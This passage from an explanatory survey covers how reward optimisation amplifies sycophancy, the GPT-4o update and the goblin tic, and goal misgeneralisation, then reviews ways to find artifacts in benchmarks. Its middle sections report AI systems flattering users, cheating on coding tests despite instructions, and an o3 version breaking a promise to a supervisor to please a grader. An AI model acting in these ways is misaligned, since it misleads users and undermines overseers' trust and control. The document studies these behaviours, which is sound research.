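where Z(x) rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

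Suppose a user is mistaken, and 60% of the time raters choose a response that agrees with the user over one that corrects the mistake. A Bradley–Terry reward model that learns this rate exactly will score the agreeing response higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. Suppose also the base policy agrees in 30% of such cases. Since exp(0.405) is 1.5, each unit of β multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5.

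| β | Odds multiplied by | Policy agrees with the mistaken user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 39% |
| 5 | 7.6 | 76% |
| 10 | 57.7 | 96% |

At β = 10 the policy almost always agrees, although the raters would still choose the correction 40% of the time.

Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Let g be 1 if a response shows some behaviour and 0 if it does not. Optimisation then changes the rate of the behaviour by

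Cov(g, exp(βr)) / Z(x),

with the covariance taken over the base policy's responses. The behaviour grows exactly when the responses that show it have a higher average weight, exp(βr), than the rest. Nothing in the formula requires the behaviour to be the reason for the higher scores. If the base policy's correct answers tend to have headings, a reward for correctness alone will also produce more headings.

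For a behaviour that is either present or absent, the covariance equals p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀), where p is the base policy's rate of the behaviour, and m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of responses with and without it. In the example at β = 1, the covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × (1.5 − 1) = 0.105, and dividing by Z = 1.15 gives the rise of 9 points. When the base policy almost never agrees with a mistake, p(1 − p) is close to zero, so the rise is small. A policy that started at 1% instead of 30% would reach only 7% at β = 5.

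The table depends on four simplifying assumptions: all agreeing responses share one score, all corrections share another, the reward model has learned from unlimited data, and training finds the exact optimum for each prompt separately. Real scores vary, and a few very high ones can reverse the result because their exponential weights grow fastest as β increases. Suppose that agreeing responses all score 1, while 99% of corrections score 0 and the other 1% score 3. Agreement then rises from 30% to 49% at β = 1, but falls to 9% at β = 3, where the few high-scoring corrections outweigh all other responses.

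Developers can also use a reward model without training the policy, by drawing N responses and keeping the one with the highest score. In the 60% example, this method, called *best-of-N*, returns a correction only if all N responses are corrections. With four responses, agreement reaches 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. The result would be the same if raters preferred agreement only 51% of the time, because best-of-N picks the top score regardless of its margin.

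### How often the reward leans towards agreement

Agreeing responses can win most comparisons and still have a lower average reward score than corrections. Shapira and colleagues show that, if the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' choices, agreeing responses have the higher average score exactly when their average log-odds of beating a correction are above zero. Suppose that nine in ten agreeing responses beat a correction 60% of the time, and that the tenth is so absurd that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of all comparisons, but the average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 4.595 = −0.095, so corrections have the higher average score. Therefore, although Meta's researchers found a weak overall preference for agreement in preference data, either agreement or correction could have the higher average score on a particular prompt.

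Shapira and colleagues measured the lean directly, using factual questions in which a user suggests an answer or challenges the model's own. For each prompt, they instructed a language model to write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that gave the correct answer. Three open reward models, all trained on human comparisons, scored the responses. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, and the correct ones did on the rest. The share was similar for all three reward models, though the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest.

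The two instructions may also have produced different styles, and the researchers did not control for length or warmth, so some of the lean could be a preference for encouraging language. The reward models had at most about 7 billion parameters, and companies may use much larger ones.

The researchers next split the prompts by the direction of the lean and applied best-of-N to a different language model. As N grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and decreased on the others. Much of this is mathematically expected, since the same reward model measured the lean and chose the responses. But the test shows that a lean measured on responses written to order can predict how another model's ordinary responses change. A version of that model trained by reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the version it started from, though this compares only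 one pair of models.

### The GPT-4o update

Developers often add several reward signals together, so changing their weights can reverse which behaviour the total reward favours. Suppose a main signal scores corrections 0.3 points above agreement, and a signal from user ratings scores agreement 0.5 points above corrections. Corrections lead by 0.22 points when the weights are 90% and 10%, but agreement leads by 0.02 when they are 60% and 40%, and optimisation then starts to push the model towards agreement.

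Something like this may have happened in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

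OpenAI's tests before launch mostly looked good. In one, a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. That test relied on measures such as thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences, so it partly repeated the feedback that had gone into the reward. It had the same weakness as testing the pear model on more photographs from the same two days. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy and decided to rely on the users' reactions.

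OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday to reduce the problem, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In its first statement, quoted by the programmer Willison (2025), OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The later account is an early assessment and reports no experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs ratings. Other changes in the update, such as those to ChatGPT's memory of its users, may also have contributed.

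### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a stranger habit to its source in more detail. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and staff began checking for verbal tics. They found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The words mostly appeared in metaphors, and the increases did not look alarming at the time.

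The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time the goblin mentions were concentrated in one personality setting. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the "Nerdy" option instructed the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so goblin mentions were about 78 times as common per response with Nerdy as without it.

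The instruction to be playful could explain some of this, but not why the habit kept growing from one model to the next. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare responses with and without "goblin" or "gremlin" to the same tasks. A reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the responses with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets checked. OpenAI had meant to reward playfulness, and creature words went with it, so they meet the covariance condition for growth. The 76.2% counts only the direction of the difference in each dataset, not the size of the bonus.

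OpenAI gave this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, mentions of goblins grew by nearly the same relative proportion without the instructions as with them. Developers also reuse a model's own responses as examples for later training. Once some of those responses mentioned goblins, the next round of training taught the model to mention them even without the reward. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

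OpenAI retired the Nerdy option in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned goblins less often. OpenAI also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy option, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress the mentions.

### Why a habit spreads to other contexts

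The exponential formula explains the growth under Nerdy but not the spread, because it optimises each prompt separately. In a real network, every prompt uses the same parameters. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied when a habit learned under one set of instructions appears under others. They trained two small language models to mention goblins, and separately to flatter users, cheat on coding tests or reason more briefly. With 15 different instructions for each habit, this produced 120 trained models. For each one, they measured

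narrowness = rate under the training instructions − average rate under other instructions.

They attribute this to a default persona that influences the model's behaviour even when it is playing another role, so training that changes the default should affect every role. To test this, they measured how far each set of instructions moved the model's internal state, before training, from its state with no instructions. The greater the distance, the narrower the habit was after training, with correlations of 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other.

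When Qwen3-4B learned to mention goblins under the instruction "You are a helpful assistant", it mentioned them in 56% of responses under that instruction and 39% of responses under other instructions. Adding a penalty for changes in its default responses cut the 39% to 4.5% without reducing the 56%. This intervention is stronger evidence for the explanation than the correlations are.

When a model learned to mention goblins under a "playful mentor" instruction, the habit stayed mostly confined to that instruction, with a narrowness of 61.9 points. This is compatible with OpenAI's account, because OpenAI compared relative growth, and goblins remained far more common with Nerdy than without it. The order of training also mattered. After goblin training with no special instructions, sycophancy that the model learned under other instructions spread more widely, with narrowness falling from 20.7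 to 7.4 points. Zhao and colleagues mostly trained on written examples instead of rewards, so their results bear more directly on OpenAI's reuse of responses than on the original reward.

### The agent that ran to the right

A habit learned in training may spread to new situations without being a goal the system pursues. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) had already studied what a trained system pursues in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts on the left and earns a reward for reaching a coin, and trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging enemies and obstacles.

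They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that in new conditions a system keeps its abilities but seems to pursue something other than what its reward was for. In CoinRun the reward was always correct, but the coin's position was an artifact of how the researchers had built the levels, like the corners where the stars and moons appeared. A later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), found that an agent trained this way got the relocated coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent, so most of its successes were probably accidental.

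Langosco and colleagues also proposed a test for whether an agent is pursuing a goal at all. They compare how well two kinds of explanation predict its path, τ. One assumes that the agent is pursuing some goal, and the other treats it as a device with fixed reactions. The behaviour counts as goal-directed if

p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ).

In a small grid world, this test assigned a 0.9999 probability of being an agent to a policy that walked to the goal's old position, and 0.07 to one that got stuck when its starting position changed. The calculation is impractical for large systems.

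An agent's learned goal can also be hard to identify. The CoinRun agent had one component that chose moves and another that estimated future reward. The estimates were highest just before the end wall, whether or not the coin was there. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it in all 114 cases. The component that estimated reward had learned to favour the wall, while the one that chose moves had learned to go right. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024) reports signs that such an agent's internal state does not represent the coin.

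Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough. However, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that training for average reward can leave the wrong goal in place if the situations that would expose it are rare enough. Language models are trained in several stages, which makes the outcome harder to predict. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore tries to predict an agent's behaviour from its whole sequence of training, using over 100 training sequences and more than 250 unfamiliar environments.

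### When a habit counts as a value

A learned tendency should do more than recur to count as a value. It should persist across contexts, influence choices and resist correction. There is no agreed definition of values for language models, but *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar one, in which values are a latent, stable structure of preferences that shows in a model's subjective judgments across many contexts.

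Persistence is the easiest of these to measure and the least informative. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) gave models a values questionnaire in more than one language, and each model's results correlated at 0.95 or higher between languages. A model could produce such results just by having a stable way of answering questionnaires. *Do LLMs Have Values?* also cites a task in which two models had to predict the emoji in a tweet and often repeated the same wrong answer. Such consistency reveals little about what either model prefers.

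Influence on choices is better evidence, especially if the choice depends on what is at stake and not on the wording. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) tested this with ethical decisions about patients. Three leading models changed their decision in 3% of cases when the researchers asked again, in fewer than 9% when the researchers paraphrased the case, and in 23% when the researchers reversed the values at stake. If the decisions came from a habit triggered by particular words, paraphrasing should have changed more of them than reversing the values did. Still, most decisions stayed the same when the values were reversed, so the values at stake only partly determined them.

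Resistance to correction is the hardest to interpret. After Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests, it accepted all of them. When instructed to refuse, it still accepted 26%, while the original model accepted none. Another of their models, which had learned to cheat on coding tasks through reinforcement learning, still cheated 54% of the time when told not to.

Further training can remove a tendency in some settings but not others. The Decoder reports that, in an Anthropic experiment with a model that had learned to cheat, RLHF made the model behave well in chat, but it remained misaligned in programming. But a tendency can also survive for reasons unrelated to values. The model kept mentioning goblins after the personality that produced the habit was gone because goblins were still in the training data, and these mentions didn't affect any important choice.

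### Is approval-seeking a value?

A sycophantic model might have learned a habit of agreeing, or it might have learned to pursue approval, which agreement usually earns. If the person judging it seemed to like being contradicted, a model with the habit would still agree, but one pursuing approval would disagree.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, built a test on this principle. Their subject was the grader, the automated process that scores a model's work, instead of a human judge. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. In one set, the grader rewarded a certain style of code while users or OpenAI's leadership preferred another style. The other set reversed the two. The measure was

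gap = (rate of the style when the grader prefers it) − (rate when the grader prefers the alternative).

A model with a fixed coding habit would have a gap near zero. The researchers put the claims in training documents because a capable model might realise it was being tested if its prompt stated a preference. To check the method, they trained three copies of another model, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, each copy's largest gaps were in favour of the party it had learned to please.

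They then applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew during the run, while the gaps between other parties changed little. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found it needed the tool to finish the task. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time if the documents said the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% if they said it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

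These results make a good case for calling the late version's tendency a value. It led to opposite actions when the model had opposite beliefs about the grader, which a verbal tic or a fixed rule could not do. It affected choices between honesty and success as well as trivial matters of style. It also helps predict behaviour in new situations. In the shorter account by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a user asked a late version for a random odd number. A stray block of data suggested that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

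Such a tendency would arguably also resist correction. A model that predicts the grader accurately gets full reward for behaving well, so training has nothing to penalise. Adding more varied situations worked in CoinRun because the coin could be separated from the right-hand wall. Constructing a training situation in which seeking the grader's approval earns less approval is much harder. Højmark and colleagues did not test this argument by trying to train the tendency away.

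The first objection is that the definition does not separate a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. In the second case, approval is part of a strategy, and the model values something else. The tendency can also depend on context, and the trend varied between evaluations. The documents also had a side effect: both copies of the early version broke fewer promises than before, probably because so many of the documents concerned honesty. In CoinRun, "move right" and "move to the wall" described the same behaviour until the researchers made the wall permeable, which shows the risk of naming a single goal too quickly.

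The evidence that ordinary sycophancy is a value is weaker. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests with user profiles show that the behaviour depends on context, but not whether a model agrees out of habit or to win approval. The o3 results do not answer that question either, because they concern automated graders and versions of a model that had no safety training. "Value" is a reasonable description of the late o3 version's behaviour on the tasks tested, as long as the word implies nothing about feelings. For sycophancy learned from raters' choices, "habit" is the safer word until someone runs the same kind of test with beliefs about what users approve of.

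The distinction affects how developers should respond. If a model has a habit of agreeing, examples in which raters reward disagreement should weaken that habit. If it pursues approval, the same examples may only teach it to recognise when raters want disagreement.

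## Tests that reveal artifacts in labelled data and benchmarks

An ordinary held-out test often cannot show whether a model relies on an artifact, so researchers use other tests that take more work. The easiest need only the examples and their labels, while others need records of where the data came from, newly written examples or access to a trained model's internals.

### Counting words

Suppose a dataset for natural language inference has equal numbers of its three labels, and the word "asleep" appears in 200 items. If the word had nothing to do with the label, about 67 of these would be contradictions, but 160 are. *Competency Problems* measures such differences with a z-statistic:

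z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here p̂ is the observed share (0.8), p₀ is the expected share (1/3) and n is the number of items with the word. The denominator, 0.033, is the typical size of a chance deviation, so z = 0.467/0.033 = 14.

SNLI has about 28,000 different words, so a test at the 1% significance level would flag around 280 by chance. The researchers therefore divided the significance level by 28,000, which raises the threshold for z to about 5. A word that occurs 200 times passes this threshold if half of its items share a label, while a word that occurs 20,000 times needs only 35%. The test therefore also finds common words with slight leanings, which a ranking by share alone would miss. In SNLI, the strongest sign of entailment was "there", and the strongest signs of neutrality were "for" and "to". "There" and "to" also appear in the worked examples for those labels in SNLI's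 instructions.

A test for words that correlate with a label will flag more words in a larger dataset, even if the annotators are no more biased. Suppose a word is equally likely to appear with either of two labels, but annotators discard a fraction r of the items that pair it with the label they don't expect. The expected label's share of the remaining items with that word is then 1/(2 − r), or about 56% if r is 0.2. Collecting more data doesn't change this share, but makes it easier to distinguish from 50%. The number of flagged words is therefore a poor way to compare bias in datasets of different sizes.

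To check whether models learn these associations between words and labels, the researchers gave a trained model single words with no context. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest. On SNLI, the model's probability for the label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the high-z words, but on a much smaller dataset it was only 2 points higher. Single words are unnatural inputs, so the effect in full sentences may differ.

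*Competency Problems* treats any such correlation as an artifact in a language-understanding task, but it makes an exception for one in its own data that reflects a fact about English. In "have a cup of tea", the phrase "of tea" belongs to "cup", and "of" almost never attaches to "have". Eisenstein regards a correlation as necessary but not sufficient for a feature to be spurious. He also shows that a word can matter without any correlation. If reviewers negated exactly half of their statements, "delicious" would be equally common in good and bad reviews, yet replacing it with "disgusting" would still reverse a review's meaning.

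*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) distinguishes features that have no effect on the label from those that the label partly depends on, and argues that the second kind is more common in language tasks. In SNLI, for example, removing "not" from a hypothesis often changes the correct label, although "not" alone does not determine it. A high z-statistic for the association between a word and a label is a good reason to examine the word, but someone who knows the task has to decide whether it is an artifact. A low z-statistic rules out only that word, because a combination of words or the length of a sentence can still reveal the label.

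### Hiding part of the input

A partial-input test can find such combinations, as the hypothesis-only classifiers did on SNLI. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) applied this test to benchmarks in which a judge model reads the log of an AI agent's run and identifies the step that caused a failure. Recognising the faulty step may require comparing it with earlier ones, as when an agent declares a book ready to be placed before it has found the book. But a simple word-based classifier that read each step separately found the faulty step in all 311 runs of one agent system, ALFAgent, and in about 95% of 3,276 runs of another. GPT-4.1, which read whole runs, found 58.8% of the ALFAgent errors.

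Each error in the benchmark was created by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step, which probably affected the wording of that step. The classifier's success shows that a judge could score highly without comparing steps. It doesn't show that GPT-4.1 or any other judge works this way.

A low score on a partial-input test does not show that a dataset is clean. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, proved this by adding code words to SNLI, one to each premise and one to each hypothesis:

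| Premise code | Hypothesis code B | Hypothesis code D | Hypothesis code F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Every row and column contains each label once, so the two code words together determine the label, but either one alone gives no information about it. On a dataset of only these nine combinations, a model given just the premise or just the hypothesis could do no better than chance, while a model given both could score 100% without understanding any of the sentences.

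Feng and colleagues found a weaker pattern of this kind in the real SNLI. A BERT classifier scored 70.1% from the hypothesis alone and 74.6% when it also received the last noun of the premise, a gain equal to about 15% of the hypothesis-only errors. For the hypothesis "The young boy is crying", adding the noun "camera" correctly changed the classifier's answer to contradiction. In the training captions, children near a camera are often smiling at it. A person would hardly consider one noun enough evidence, and a hypothesis-only test cannot detect this clue.

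Datasets built to defeat models given only part of the input can still contain artifacts. SWAG, a multiple-choice benchmark, uses answer options selected to fool a group of simple classifiers, some of which were given only part of the input. BERT, a stronger model given the full input, then solved the benchmark easily.

How many shortcuts a test finds also depends on its scoring rules. *Do Composed Image Retrieval Benchmarks Require Multimodal Composition?* (2026) examined searches that combine a picture with text describing a change to it. It counted a search as having a shortcut if any of several systems ranked the target among its top K results using only the picture or only the text. A larger K flags more searches, so the shortcut rate means little unless K is reported, but ranking the datasets by this rate gave about the same order across values of K.

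Mistakes in the software can hide problems too. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) reports that an earlier version of its program had filled in some model answers from the answer key. After this was fixed, the models unanimously disagreed with the key in eleven times as many cases.

### Training on the test set

A model that has not trained on a benchmark may miss its patterns, so Chandak and colleagues trained theirs on half of the items. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to every item. Its *test-set stress test* splits the questions into parts, typically five, trains a text-only model on all but one part and has it answer the questions in the remaining part. Repeating this for each part gives every question an answer from a model that did not train on it. The model's confidence in the correct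 answer is the question's guessability score, s(x).

They ran the test with Qwen2.5-7B on four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Text only, before training | Text only, after training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV-Bench (images) | 40.1% | 73.4% | +33.3 points |
| VSI-Bench (videos of rooms) | 25.0% | 56.4% | +31.4 |
| MMMU (academic subjects) | 34.9% | 43.5% | +8.6 |
| VideoMME (general video) | 35.3% | 41.7% | +6.4 |

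Some of the gain comes from learning which answers are common. Always choosing the most common answer would score 43.1% on CV-Bench and 34.0% on VSI-Bench, but the trained models scored 30 and 22 points higher than that. Both benchmarks use questions generated from templates, which may explain why scores rose so much more on them than on the other two benchmarks.

A simpler version of the test uses decision trees and hand-picked features, so it can show which ones matter. In VSI-Bench's questions about object size, nearly all of the trees' predictive power came from the average size of the type of object asked about. The benchmark also asks in what order objects appear in a video, and all 50 correct answers that included a clock put it fourth.

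Some of these patterns reflect facts about the world rather than how the data was collected. Most refrigerators are between 150 and 180 centimetres tall, and a model that has learned this can estimate a refrigerator's height without using the image. Brown and colleagues still count this as a shortcut, because it makes the image unnecessary in a benchmark meant to test vision. A high s(x) therefore means that a question is easy to guess, whether or not a collection artifact is the cause.

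Models that see the video can learn these patterns too. The team trained LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 new questions made the same way as VSI-Bench's. Its score rose from 36.7% to 57.1% with the videos and from 25.9% to 44.7% without them, so most of the improvement did not require the videos.

To clean VSI-Bench, the researchers repeatedly removed a small batch of the most guessable questions and rescored the rest, because each removal changes how guessable the remaining questions are. On the cleaned version, the trained LLaVA model's advantage from seeing the videos grew from 12.4 to 16.6 points, while the untrained model's barely changed, from 10.8 to 11.0. Removing questions with predictable answers may leave the benchmark with too many unusual rooms and objects.

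A low score on the stress test gives only a lower limit on how guessable a benchmark is, because a stronger model might find subtler clues.

### Holding out whole sources

If a dataset records which hospital, annotator or website each item came from, researchers can train a model on some sources and test it on the others. Geva and colleagues did this with annotators, and Zech and colleagues with hospitals. A drop in accuracy may mean that the model relied on cues specific to its training sources, but it could also mean that the new source has harder cases, so researchers need a follow-up test like the one Geva and colleagues ran.

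*Systematic auditing is essential to debiasing machine learning in biology* follows similar steps to audit models that predict which proteins interact. It compares their performance on the usual test split and on an independent dataset. If the results suggest a bias, the auditors change the training data or the model to test one suspected cause at a time.

A model that does equally well on new sources may still be using a clue that the old and new sources share. *Competency Problems* notes that adding annotators averages out their personal habits but not shared ones, such as those picked up from the instructions. A new annotator who read SNLI's worked example might also use "outdoors" when writing an entailed sentence, so a test on new annotators' examples would not reveal that clue.

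Records of where each example came from are useful even without retraining a model. AFTraj, one of the benchmarks that Xu and Gao examined, contains 108 failures that researchers planted and 55 that agents made on their own. GPT-4.1 and a word-based classifier that read one turn at a time each identified 82 of the 163. But the classifier identified more of the planted failures (65.7% to 48.1%), and GPT-4.1 identified more of the natural ones (54.5% to 20.0%), so the tie depended on the mix of failures in the benchmark. Some of the difference may come from the subject matter, because all the coding failures were planted and most of the natural ones came from other kinds of task.

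### Changing one thing at a time

Researchers can test whether a particular model uses a clue by changing the input and seeing how its answer changes. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes two such tests. An *invariance test* changes something that should not affect the label, such as the light on a pear. A *sensitivity test* makes the smallest change that should reverse the label, such as replacing ripe skin with unripe skin in the same light. A model that relies on shadows would fail both. A *contrast set* is a collection of test items that people have edited slightly by hand, usually in ways that change the correct answer.

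*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) uses such edits to test whether a model that receives both sentences ignores the premise, a question that hypothesis-only tests leave open.

Xu and Gao's study shows how editing a benchmark's logs can reveal an artifact. In 310 of the 311 ALFAgent runs, the log contained the agent's written reasoning up to the faulty step and none afterwards, because of how the benchmark's makers resumed the run after planting the error. Xu and Gao fine-tuned two small language models on the benchmark, twice each, and all four resulting judges scored between 99.7% and 100%. The researchers then filled the empty steps with plausible reasoning and left the error where it was.

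The two smaller judges lost 98 and 99 points, and the two larger ones lost 31 and 36. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had not been fine-tuned, lost 4 and 9 points. The larger model had lost only 4.5 points in the same test before fine-tuning, so the added text alone cannot explain the large losses.

The fine-tuned judges depended on where the reasoning stopped, but at most 8.4% of their answers moved to the new final step. In their other wrong answers, they chose a different step after the error. A test that counted only answers that moved to the final step would have missed most of the problem.

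An edit can also leave most of the clue in place. After another model reworded 285 faulty steps, the word-based classifier still found 273 of them. GPT-4.1's accuracy hardly changed after the rewording, but since most of the clue remained, this doesn't show that GPT-4.1 did not rely on the wording.

Edited examples can have artifacts of their own. Suppose that 60% of the reviews containing "film" are positive. If editors always reverse the opinion and leave the word in place, 40% of the edited reviews containing it will be positive, so the correlation has only changed direction. In general, if p is the original share of positive labels and s is the share of edits that change the label, the new share is

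p′ = p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s,

which is 50% for any p when s is one half. This assumes that the chance of a label change does not depend on the word or the original label. *Competency Problems* found results consistent with this in two contrast sets. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, the typical word had an s of 0.43, and nearly all word correlations in the edited questions were within the range expected from chance. In a set of film reviews, the editors always reversed the label, and the edited reviews had about as many word correlations as the originals.

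### Ranking recorded attributes

Counterfactual tests require someone to suspect a feature first. G-AUDIT, a method from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, instead ranks every attribute recorded with a dataset. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, define an attribute's *utility* as how much it reveals about the label:

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

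H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label Y, and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the attribute A. If half the pears are ripe, the uncertainty is 1 bit. When the shadows match the label 90% of the time, knowing them leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so their utility is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53. G-AUDIT then adjusts this value for chance and for the number of categories.

An attribute's *detectability* is how well a model can infer it from the input. G-AUDIT trains a model to predict the attribute and measures how much the predictions reveal about the attribute's true value. Both scores matter, because a model cannot use the hospital a scan came from if nothing in the scan indicates it.

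The audit of ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, gave these scores for telling malignant lesions from benign ones:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
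| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The original height and width were easy to detect even though the researchers had resized all the images to the same dimensions. They probably stand in for the camera or the clinic. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*, from August 2026, gives the example of a dataset from a cancer clinic and a general dermatology clinic. The clinics had different cameras, and the cancer clinic often photographed lesions beside a ruler, so a model could associate rulers with cancer.

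Even a utility of 0.05 means that a two-valued attribute matches evenly split labels about 63% of the time. To estimate the possible harm, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial mark to the images, varied how closely it matched the label, and trained a model on each version. They then tested the models on images where the mark always indicated the wrong label. When the mark's utility in training equalled that of the top-ranked attributes, AUC fell by about 0.2. This is close to a worst case, because the mark was always visible and its link to the label was completely reversed.

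Some attributes are easy to predict only because the disease is visible. For example, if one clinic treats most of the cancers, a model could guess the clinic by recognising cancer. When the label affects the input in this way, G-AUDIT trains separate attribute predictors for each label. When the input determines the label, as when annotators judge a text, this correction could create false links, so G-AUDIT omits it.

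One dataset contained 5,201 passages from health records, and the task was to recognise language that stigmatises patients. Clinical specialty had more utility than the patient's race or sex in two of the three versions of the task. A model that relied on specialty could still treat groups differently, because all the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were female and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black.

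*Data AUDIT* (2023), the forerunner of G-AUDIT, used results from hundreds of trained models to show that such screening reliably finds artifacts people can barely see. But the screening can rank only recorded attributes. ISIC's records did not include rulers, so the audit could have detected them only indirectly, for example through the year or the image size. A high score also does not show that an attribute is an artifact. Age, for example, may be legitimate evidence of cancer, and judging whether it is requires medical knowledge.

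### Heatmaps and internal features

Heatmaps called saliency maps revealed the copyright tag on the horse photographs, which suggests that they can find artifacts nobody suspects. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by planting artifacts in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. In each dataset, they gave one class of images a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background.

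The researchers first confirmed that the trained models relied on the artifact. Adding it to images of other classes changed the prediction to the planted class more than 85% of the time, compared with less than 10% for normal models. They then compared four kinds of saliency map:

- When an image contained the tag or the stripes, the maps usually highlighted them. They did not reliably reveal the blur.
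- The maps also highlighted the tag for normal models that did not use it, so they raised false alarms.
- When an image did not contain the artifact, the maps gave no clear sign that the model was faulty.

The last result depends on how different two maps must be for someone to notice. For three of the four methods, the faulty and normal models' maps of ordinary hand X-rays did differ, with a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak on the paper's scale. But an auditor with only the faulty model would have nothing to compare its maps with. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) builds on such comparisons between faulty and normal models, and argues that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown artifacts.

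Adebayo and colleagues also tested *concept activation*. The user supplies images that show a concept, such as a hospital tag. The method finds the direction in the model's internal state that represents the concept and measures whether moving in that direction makes a class more likely. It detected the tag and the stripes with fewer false alarms than the saliency maps, but only when the user tested for those concepts. It detected the blur poorly even when the user tested for it. A third approach, which ranks training images by their influence on a prediction, also required the user to know which artifact to look for.

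In another experiment, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, indicated on a scale of 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Participants who weren't warned about possible artifacts gave the faulty model a median of 3 with each kind of explanation and 4 without an explanation. The explanations made them more cautious, but not enough to reject the model. Among those who were warned, only the group using concept activation rejected it, with a median of 2.

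The horse tag was easier to detect because it was clearly visible and fairly common. Anyone looking through enough heatmaps was likely to see it highlighted, whereas a blurred background or a trace of the scanner has no obvious location. The experiments also covered only image classifiers and a few explanation methods, so newer ways of examining internal features might do better.

| Test | What it needs | Main blind spots |
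|---|---|---|
| Word–label statistics | Texts and labels | Combinations of words; cannot tell artifacts from real evidence |
| Partial-input test | A model trained on part of the input | Clues that need both parts; whether full-input models use the clue |
| Test-set stress test | Repeated training on the benchmark's text | Clues in images; text clues too subtle for the model used |
| Source hold-out | A record of each item's source | Clues that all sources share |
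| Contrast sets and counterfactual pairs | Careful edits and a model to test | Features nobody thought to change; clues that survive the edit |
| G-AUDIT | Recorded attributes for each item | Unrecorded attributes; whether a given model uses the attribute |
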